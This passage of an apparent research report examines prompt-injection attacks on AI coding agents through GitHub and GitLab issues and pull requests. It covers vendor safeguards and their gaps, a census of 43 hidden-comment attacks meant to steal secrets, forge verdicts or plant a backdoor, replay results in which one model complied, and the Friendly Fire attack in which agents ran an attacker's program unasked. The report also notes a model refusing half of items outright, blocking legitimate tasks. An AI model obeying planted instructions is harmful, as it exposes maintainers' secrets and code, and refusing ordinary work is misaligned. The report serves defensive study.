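GitHub's pages conflict on who can start the agent. According to the documentation, starting it requires write access, but the bug bounty rules let anyone who can assign issues assign the agent. That would include people with the "triage" role, who can assign issues but cannot push code. They could then start an agent that pushes code for them. The documentation is probably right, since GitHub repeats the write-access rule on several pages, but a project with many triagers should test whether they can start the agent.

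Copilot is normally limited to a new branch, but if someone mentions it on an existing pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch. A reviewer may already have approved the earlier code. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, new code cancels an approval if the project requires reviews and has turned on the setting that dismisses stale approvals. Without that setting, the old approval presumably still counts, even though the reviewer never saw Copilot's addition.

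*Review output from Copilot*, in GitHub's documentation, states that if a developer asks Copilot for a change, that developer's own approval doesn't count toward the required reviews. This stops developers from using Copilot to get around a two-person rule, and it also means that a second person reviews any planted code. A sole maintainer has no one else to approve changes, so they will probably leave the requirement off and merge alone.

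Copilot also scans its own code before finishing, using CodeQL, GitHub's program for finding security flaws, and a scanner for passwords and keys. An administrator can turn these checks off. CodeQL might catch some of the insecure fixes that researchers obtained with misleading bug reports, but a clean result would be weak evidence of safety, because other scanners missed most of the patches from successful attacks in the newest of those studies.

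### Network access, secrets and logs

In July 2026, GitHub warned that the firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". It covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers or the project's setup steps, which run before the agent begins. Zhade explains that GitHub lets MCP traffic bypass the firewall to keep the agent usable. A project that connects an MCP server with internet access therefore gives the agent a route to the internet that the firewall doesn't check.

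When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This could alert a reviewer to an attack that isn't visible in the code. The Trail of Bits attack would not have triggered this warning, because the script came from an allowed site.

Limiting what the agent can read is more reliable than watching where it sends data. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the cloud agent cannot access other repositories and receives only the secrets the project has added to a separate Copilot environment. GitHub also revokes the agent's access token when the session ends. These limits would prevent a leak like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated, in which the agent read its user's private repositories. They don't protect secrets the agent has, such as the credentials Copilot exposed in Guan's attack.

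Besides the session logs, GitHub gives administrators an audit log. It also signs Copilot's commits, which then appear as "Verified". The signature shows that Copilot made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. It is not evidence that the code is safe, because a backdoor that Copilot wrote on a stranger's instructions would also appear as "Verified".

### Human checks that projects can turn off

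Zhade wrote that GitHub's guidelines always keep a person involved. GitHub has since made three of the human steps optional.

| Date in 2026 | New option | What a person no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | CI workflows run as soon as Copilot pushes code | Approve each run |
| 2 June | Automations start Copilot on a schedule or an event | Start each task |
| 1 September | Copilot's review counts as a required approval | Give one of the approvals |

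The defaults are still cautious. GitHub's settings guide warns that skipping workflow approval could let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or access its secrets. But a project can choose all three options for sensible reasons, such as faster tests or a shortage of reviewers, and the final merge is then the only human check left. The *Application card* also mentions an "agent merge" option in Copilot's desktop app, so a person may not always make that decision either.

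When GitHub introduced automations for private and internal repositories, it said support for public ones was "coming soon". The default rule against events from outsiders would matter much more on a public project, because anyone could open an issue.

An administrator may find it hard to check how colleagues have set up automations. According to GitHub, anyone with write access can create an automation, and only its creator can see it. GitHub doesn't store automations in the repository, so nobody reviews changes to them. The sessions they start are visible, but only after the agent has run. An administrator can disable automations for the whole repository.

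Copilot may be able to both write a change and approve it, if two new GitHub options apply to the same pull request. On 27 August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own cloud agent. Five days later, it added an option to let Copilot approve pull requests, and the announcement doesn't exclude the agent's. The cloud agent cannot approve pull requests, but the reviewer is a separate feature, so that rule doesn't settle whether the reviewer can approve the agent's changes.

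GitHub lets administrators choose which files Copilot may approve. A project could let it approve documentation and keep people responsible for approving source code, lock files and workflows. Copilot's approval also lapses when someone pushes new commits. Both limits help, but neither makes Copilot an independent reviewer, because it reads the pull request's title and description, which the cloud agent wrote after reading the issue. If text planted in the issue influenced that description, Copilot starts its review with a misleading account of the change.

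### GitLab's controls by type of agent

GitLab's controls depend on where the agent runs. In the Duo Agent Platform, a flow is a sequence of steps that one or more agents carry out, usually on a separate machine. Other agents run in the developer's editor or terminal, or in a chat on GitLab's website. The table lists the controls that GitLab documented in June 2026.

| | Flows on a separate machine | Editor and terminal agents | Chat on GitLab's website |
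|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Sandbox blocks outside sites, with configurable lists | Unrestricted | Writes only to GitLab |
| Acts as | A service account combined with the user | The user | The user |
| Approval during the work | None | User approves terminal commands and writes to GitLab | User approves writes to GitLab |
| Main precondition weakened | Rights | Acceptance | Acceptance |
| What could still happen | The flow posts private data in a public comment | The user approves a harmful command | The user installs a malicious package that the chat suggested |

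GitLab doesn't describe a rule like Copilot's about outsiders' comments. It also doesn't mention limiting the agent to one branch, so a project would have to rely on its ordinary branch rules. Editor and chat agents act as the user, so it may also be hard to tell the agent's actions from the user's in GitLab's records.

GitLab states that the sandbox and the other limits on flows "break the lethal trifecta", but its own example suggests that this is too optimistic for public projects. In that example, a developer assigns a review agent to an outsider's merge request. The agent follows planted instructions, reads an access token on the machine where it runs, and posts the token in its review. The sandbox can stop the agent from contacting the attacker's server, but the attacker can still read the token in the public comment. On a private project, only people with access could see the comment.

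The limit on which files agents can read is more promising. GitLab lets flows and editor agents read only files that Git tracks, and a project can block additional files. That should stop an agent's file-reading tool from opening an untracked password file like the one in the Ghostcommit attack. A terminal command could still open the file, but the user would have to approve the command first.

GitLab also uses a service from HiddenLayer, an AI security company, to scan prompts for injection. The default on GitLab.com is "Log only", which records suspected attacks for later investigation but doesn't block them. A group's owner can choose to block them, which may interrupt legitimate work, or turn scanning off so that no prompts go to an outside service.

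For teams that build their own flows, GitLab recommends splitting a review between two agents:

1. The reader can open the merge request and the project's files but cannot post anything.
2. It writes a summary for the second agent.
3. The writer sees the summary and has a single tool, which posts a comment.

A command in the merge request therefore never reaches an agent that can both read private data and publish it. GitLab accepts that the reader's analysis may get worse if it reads planted instructions. The summary is the weak point, because the reader could still follow those instructions and put private text or a false verdict in it, which the writer would then post. GitLab's sample prompt for the writer also has a field for merge request details. If a developer filled it with the outsider's description, any instructions planted there would reach the writer too.

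### What each vendor treats as a vulnerability

Khan reported that GitHub doesn't count prompt injection alone, which still matches GitHub's policy. As of May 2026, GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* excludes reports that only show outside text influencing Copilot, even if the text is invisible. A report may qualify if the attack also bypasses a permission, exposes data from another repository or acts without a required confirmation. The policy only covers rewards, so GitHub may still fix a problem it doesn't pay for.

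GitHub's current Copilot rules are more specific than the May list. For the cloud agent, a report must show that the agent reached something outside its repository or that its changes landed without the required review. The table below applies these rules to attacks from 2025. The verdicts are interpretations, not decisions by GitHub.

| Attack | Would it qualify now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in Copilot's pull request (Trail of Bits) | Probably not | A person still had to review the change |
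| Issue changed after assignment (Khan) | Yes | A workflow ran without the promised approval |
| CamoLeak (Legit Security) | Yes | Copilot exposed data from private repositories |
| Leak through GitHub's MCP server (Invariant Labs) | No | The server did only what the user's token allowed |
| Malicious package suggested by Copilot Chat (Legit Security) | No | The user decides whether to install it |

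GitHub's *Raising the bar* gives two reasons for this approach. First, GitHub wants researchers to demonstrate real harm, because a growing number of the reports it receives show none. Second, it believes users share responsibility for security. If someone asks an AI tool to analyse untrusted text, GitHub considers "the user's decision to trust that content" to be the security boundary.

This is reasonable for a developer who downloads a stranger's program and runs it. It is less convincing for a maintainer who asks an agent to summarise the open issues, because people normally read an issue to find out whether to trust it. It is least convincing for hidden text, because people can't decide to trust text they don't know is there.

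The policy may also discourage researchers from reporting new ways to hide text, since they would have to build a more harmful attack to get paid. GitHub's payment to Guan, whose hidden comment led to exposed credentials, fits a policy of paying for the harm rather than the injection.

Microsoft, which handles reports about Copilot Chat in VS Code, typically doesn't pay for injections that affect only the attacker. A planted issue affects whoever asks Copilot about it, so this exclusion alone wouldn't rule out payment for a report like Stepankin's.

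GitLab seems to draw a similar boundary for Duo, although Legit Security says GitLab acknowledged the injection itself as a security issue. GitLab gave a CVE number to the flaw that let a hidden comment expose a confidential title, but had closed an earlier report that only showed how to hide text. In its guidance on agents, GitLab doesn't define when an injection becomes a vulnerability. It assumes some attacks will go undetected and advises projects to give each agent only the access it needs. Both companies have fixed attacks that exposed data to someone with no right to see it.

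### What human review can catch

Nearly all the remaining attack outcomes can be prevented only if a person notices something wrong. On GitHub, a reviewer can see the changed lines, Copilot's description, any firewall warnings and a link to the session log. The changed lines are the best evidence because they include every committed change, regardless of any planted text. The log also shows the commands Copilot ran, but a reviewer has little reason to open it for a routine task.

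Since September, every Copilot review on GitHub has stated whether the pull request looks ready to approve, even on projects where that assessment doesn't count as an approval. This may save time on harmless changes, but a reviewer who sees a favourable assessment first may read less carefully. The *Application card* warns users about relying too much on AI output and says that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes. It advises projects to use Copilot's review to supplement a person's.

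Approval fatigue further weakens the human check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maintainer approves 20 of Copilot's workflow runs every working day and that one run a year is malicious. Over 250 working days, 4,999 of the maintainer's 5,000 approvals would be correct. A maintainer who stopped checking the runs in January would probably notice no difference until the attack. If developers then automate the approvals, as Khan fears, perhaps with a quick check by a language model, people will read only the original issue.

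Fewer and more informative approval requests would help. GitHub advises reviewers to be especially alert to changes in workflow files before approving a run. A project that keeps its secrets behind a separate approval, as Proulx recommends, could let ordinary tests run without approval unless Copilot has changed a workflow, so that each request would give the maintainer a specific change to check.

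How often reviewers catch malicious changes written by agents is still unknown. The vendors' documentation gives no figure, and independent reviewers didn't examine the changes produced in the main demonstrations. The closest evidence is indirect. The Ghostcommit researchers found that most merged pull requests in their sample had received no substantive review, but they weren't studying malicious changes. Trad and colleagues measured how well language models recognise a known type of attack, not how well maintainers do while working through a review queue.

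A company could measure how often its reviewers miss flaws by adding harmless test flaws to some of its agents' pull requests, with management's consent and a block on merging them. The reviewers would have to know that such tests happen but not when. Without such tests, a project that relies on review to stop backdoors doesn't know how often review fails.

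## Whether the attacks occur in practice and work on current models

In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published the first large count of hidden text addressed to AI agents on GitHub. They found 43 attacks in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million items. They then tried all 43 on five recent models.

### How the census found the attacks

The census combined a complete collection of public issues and pull requests with a sample from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The complete collection held the 95.1 million issues and pull requests that people and bots created from June to September 2026, without their comments. GH Archive added about 47.6 million items from August 2025 onwards, including comments and reviews. In August 2026, the archive held only roughly 2% of the issues in the complete collection. Because comments came only from the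 archive, the census covers them much less thoroughly than issues.

Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of GitHub text for phrases typical of prompt injection. Of the 123 candidates, 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or people discussing such attacks. They therefore searched for text in HTML comments, whatever its wording, and narrowed the results in stages.

| Step | Items left |
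|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, leaving out routine markers from bots | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model suspects an instruction to an AI agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| The text isn't just a copy of the project's template | 5,251 |
| A person confirms that the text addresses an AI agent | 2,281 |
| The text is an attack | 43 |

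The stronger model labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but manual review reduced the count to 43. The reviewers read 5,251 items and agreed with only 32 of the model's attack labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the model had labelled as harmless attempts to steer an agent's writing. They couldn't recover anything that the fast model had missed.

Security researchers may have carried out some of the 43 attacks. Nakibly and Babo left out 11 clearly labelled, harmless tests, but kept six attacks that sent data to services researchers often use, because criminals can use those services too.

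The count is a minimum because it includes only text in HTML comments. It would have missed three of the main demonstrations from 2025, by Trail of Bits, Khan and Invariant Labs.

### What the attackers wanted

The published list of attacks gives the following breakdown by goal and by the kind of agent that the text addressed.

| Goal | Issue triage agent | CI agent | Code review agent | Any coding agent or assistant | Total |
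|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Use the agent for a side job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

Triage agents sort and label new issues, usually in a CI workflow. Most attacks on triage and CI agents therefore target agents that start automatically, which are outside the scope here. These agents suit attackers because no maintainer has to start them.

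Of the 16 side jobs, which look more relevant, 11 came from a single account. To gain popularity, it filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, telling any agent that took on the work to star its projects and follow the account. Without those 11, only eight attacks addressed coding agents in general, or about one in 18 million items. The Kings_Herald request is the only one that Nakibly and Babo describe as a backdoor.

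Attackers chose some of their targets carefully. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine included the names of the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably read the project's workflow files.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, and only one targeted project, Microsoft's Wassette, had deleted the issue or merge request that contained the attack. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so a maintainer who later asks an agent to look through old issues could still expose the agent to the attack.

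### The attacks replayed on five models

To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each model the text of an issue or pull request and a role, such as labelling issues or writing code. The model could call tools to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment, but the tools were simulated and did nothing. Each model received every item in raw form and again without HTML comments, which makes 43 × 5 × 2 = 430 runs.

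| Model | Complied with raw text | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer to raw text | Gave no answer to filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight attacks (19%), one of them only in part. Seven of the eight addressed triage agents and the other addressed a CI agent. Luna carried out none of the 19 attacks that addressed any coding agent or assistant. This is only weak evidence that coding agents are safe, because 11 of those 19 were the same bait issue.

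Opus gave no answer to half of the raw items. This blocks both the attack and the legitimate task, so an outsider who can't control an agent may still be able to stop it from handling an issue.

No model complied once the HTML comments were removed. That result was almost certain in advance, because every attack in the set was in an HTML comment, and because Nakibly and Babo counted an action as compliance only if the same model didn't take it on the filtered text. The comparison confirms that the hidden text caused Luna's actions, but it doesn't test how well a filter works on text hidden elsewhere.

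Each model gave only one response per item, so the test could miss attacks that work occasionally. If every attack had an independent 5% chance of success, a model would resist all 43 about 11% of the time. The test also ended after the first response, which made attacks that need several steps less likely to succeed. The attackers couldn't revise their texts, some of which were months old and written for a different agent.

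Simulated tools can make an attack appear to fail when it would work on a real machine. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulation-based benchmarks with live CI runs in which 14 attack routes had succeeded. The best benchmark missed 10 of these routes and the other two missed all 14, because the simulated machine lacked details such as a stored credential. Nakibly and Babo's replay is less prone to this error because they counted the actions the model attempted, whether or not the tool returned anything.

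### Friendly Fire

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes Friendly Fire, an attack refined by experts that Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They added a few files to a copy of an open-source library and asked the agent to test its security. The library's documentation recommended the attacker's program as a routine check, and the agent ran it on the user's machine without asking.

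Milanov and Khlaaf developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, the newer Claude models noticed something wrong with the added files but ran the program anyway. AI Now Institute says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate.

The attack works only in a mode where a classifier approves commands it considers safe, so that the user doesn't have to. The Hacker News notes that users must turn this mode on themselves, and that nobody has reported the attack outside the laboratory.

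In Friendly Fire, AI Now Institute considered a malicious maintainer or a compromised package, not an attack through an issue, and no malicious code entered a project. An outsider could propose similar files in a merge request, and a maintainer might ask an agent to check them, but Milanov and Khlaaf didn't report testing this.

The researchers conclude that better models can't fix the weakness, and advise against giving untrusted text to any agent that can run code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, who agrees that better models won't fix it but disagrees that the finding undermines AI's role in security work. He blames a setup in which one process reads untrusted text, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems. His narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because separating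 those capabilities would limit the damage even if the model were fooled.

### Crude attacks and refined ones

The replay and Friendly Fire don't contradict each other. They tested different models, and the three Claude models in the replay are newer than those in Friendly Fire. More importantly, they selected attacks differently. The census collected whatever people had posted, including careless attempts by people who may never have tried their text on an agent, whereas AI Now Institute published an attack because it worked.

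Refining an attack can make it much more successful against the same agent. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in repository files. Data theft succeeded in 2.9% of cases with a single blind attempt and in 76.5% when their system chose where to plant the attack and revised it against the target.

The user's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a study in which the same malicious repository, with the same model, was 4.5 times as likely to compromise the agent under one type of task as under another. In Friendly Fire, the user had asked for security testing, so running a supposed security check seemed to be part of the job. A triage agent that only has to label an issue has less reason to run anything.

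The replay therefore provides some evidence about the attempts that a typical project might have received by late 2026, and Friendly Fire about what a patient attacker could achieve. The replay may matter more to maintainers of a small project with little worth stealing. Maintainers of a widely used library have to consider Friendly Fire, because an attacker may think the library is worth rehearsing for in private, and the census wouldn't reveal those rehearsals.

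### Resistance in system cards and independent tests

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now often include success rates for prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) resisted every attack over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

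Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did worse in the coding test. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reports an attack success rate of 0.7% for one attempt and 17.5% for 200, with extended thinking turned off. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 200 would have been about 75%. The lower figure suggests that repeated attempts kept failing in most test cases but succeeded much more easily in a few, which a real attacker would look for.

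Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs a more general test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 5.9% for Sonnet 5 and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Friendly Fire worked on all three of these latter models, so a model with a low average rate can still be vulnerable to one well-designed attack.

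Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so its products may be better protected. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes that score to OpenAI. The score would mean the model failed about 2.9% of the tests, but that rate can't be compared with a rate for 15 attempts on a different test.

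Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, which is useful because most published figures come from the models' developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives attack success rates within 15 attempts, ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A project that runs an open model on its own servers may therefore be much more exposed than one that uses the strongest commercial models.

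IssueTrojanBench, from Concordia University, is the test closest to the attacks discussed here, and its results were much worse than those in the system cards. It gives malicious issues to Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) reports that, in 4,176 runs, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every protection in the agent and the model. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) gives a rate of 79.2% for Codex Desktop. Whenever an attack failed, the model had refused, and the software around it had blocked nothing. This differs from Ghostcommit, where the same model leaked secrets in some tools and refused in another.

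| Test | Agent or model | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 | Off | 0% |
| Gray Swan's general test | Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 | Not clear | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 15 | Not clear | 2.3% |
| IssueTrojanBench | Cursor, Claude Code, Codex Desktop | 4,176 runs with 696 prepared issues | The products' own | 66.5% |
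| Census replay | Claude Opus 5.5 | One per attack | None | 0 of 43 |

The gap may be partly due to the models, since IssueTrojanBench used GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are older than most of the others in the table. The malicious request was also in the issue that the agent had to resolve, where it is harder to distinguish from legitimate work than a command in a web page. But the 696 issues are variants of only six originals from two Python projects, so the 66.5% may not apply to issues in general.

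The number of attempts also doesn't show whether the attacker adapted after each failure. Fifteen prepared texts are a weaker test than 15 attempts by someone who learns from each failure. The replay used fixed texts, and IssueTrojanBench used a prepared set. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models already scored too high on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal further progress. OpenAI therefore trained a model to act as the attacker and search for new weaknesses.

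### Evidence of real incidents

There appears to be no confirmed public case since the start of 2025 in which an issue or merge request led an agent outside CI to commit malicious code, though several real events come close. This conclusion is based on press reports, incident lists and the census, which can't rule out cases that nobody noticed or published.

The clearest sign that attackers write for coding agents is a file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file was disguised as engineering guidelines for Codex and contained instructions to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack. When the company tested the file, mostly with a harmless substitute for the package, Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts,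 a much higher rate than the replay of the 43 GitHub attacks would suggest. But the file was in the Downloads folder, and the attack targeted the computer and involved no commit to a project.

In another case, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction for agents to delete the tool's tests and code. AI Now Institute reports that Claude Code detected the instruction but other agents did not. This reverses the roles in an attack through an issue, because the maintainer targeted the project's users.

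AI Now Institute also cites a report by the company Tenet. According to its title, one fake bug report hijacked a large company's agent and then more than 100 others. The bug report was in Sentry, a service that collects error messages from running software. The Hacker News reports that the attack had an 85% success rate and resulted in code execution, but it doesn't mention a malicious commit.

SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a review of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. It highlights the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, malware that spread through software packages, and a malicious package that a Claude model published during a test. The malware used configuration files for coding assistants, but none of the three summaries describes an issue or merge request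 that led an agent to commit malicious code.

Such lists may also include demonstrations, as the OECD's did with CamoLeak. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) refers to direct harm to developers, but it describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN researchers.

Hidden text can influence agents on real projects. Fleet, a device management project, uses a hidden line in its pull request template to ask agents to identify themselves. In the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined, the contributor's agent did so. The request was harmless and came from the project itself, so the example is evidence that hidden text reaches working agents, but not that they would obey an attacker.

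Successful attacks may be hard to recognise, because a team that found the resulting flaw months later might take it for an ordinary mistake by the agent. On a public project, an investigator could start from the 34 attacks still online and look for pull requests that agents opened in response. Only people with access to a private project could check it this way.
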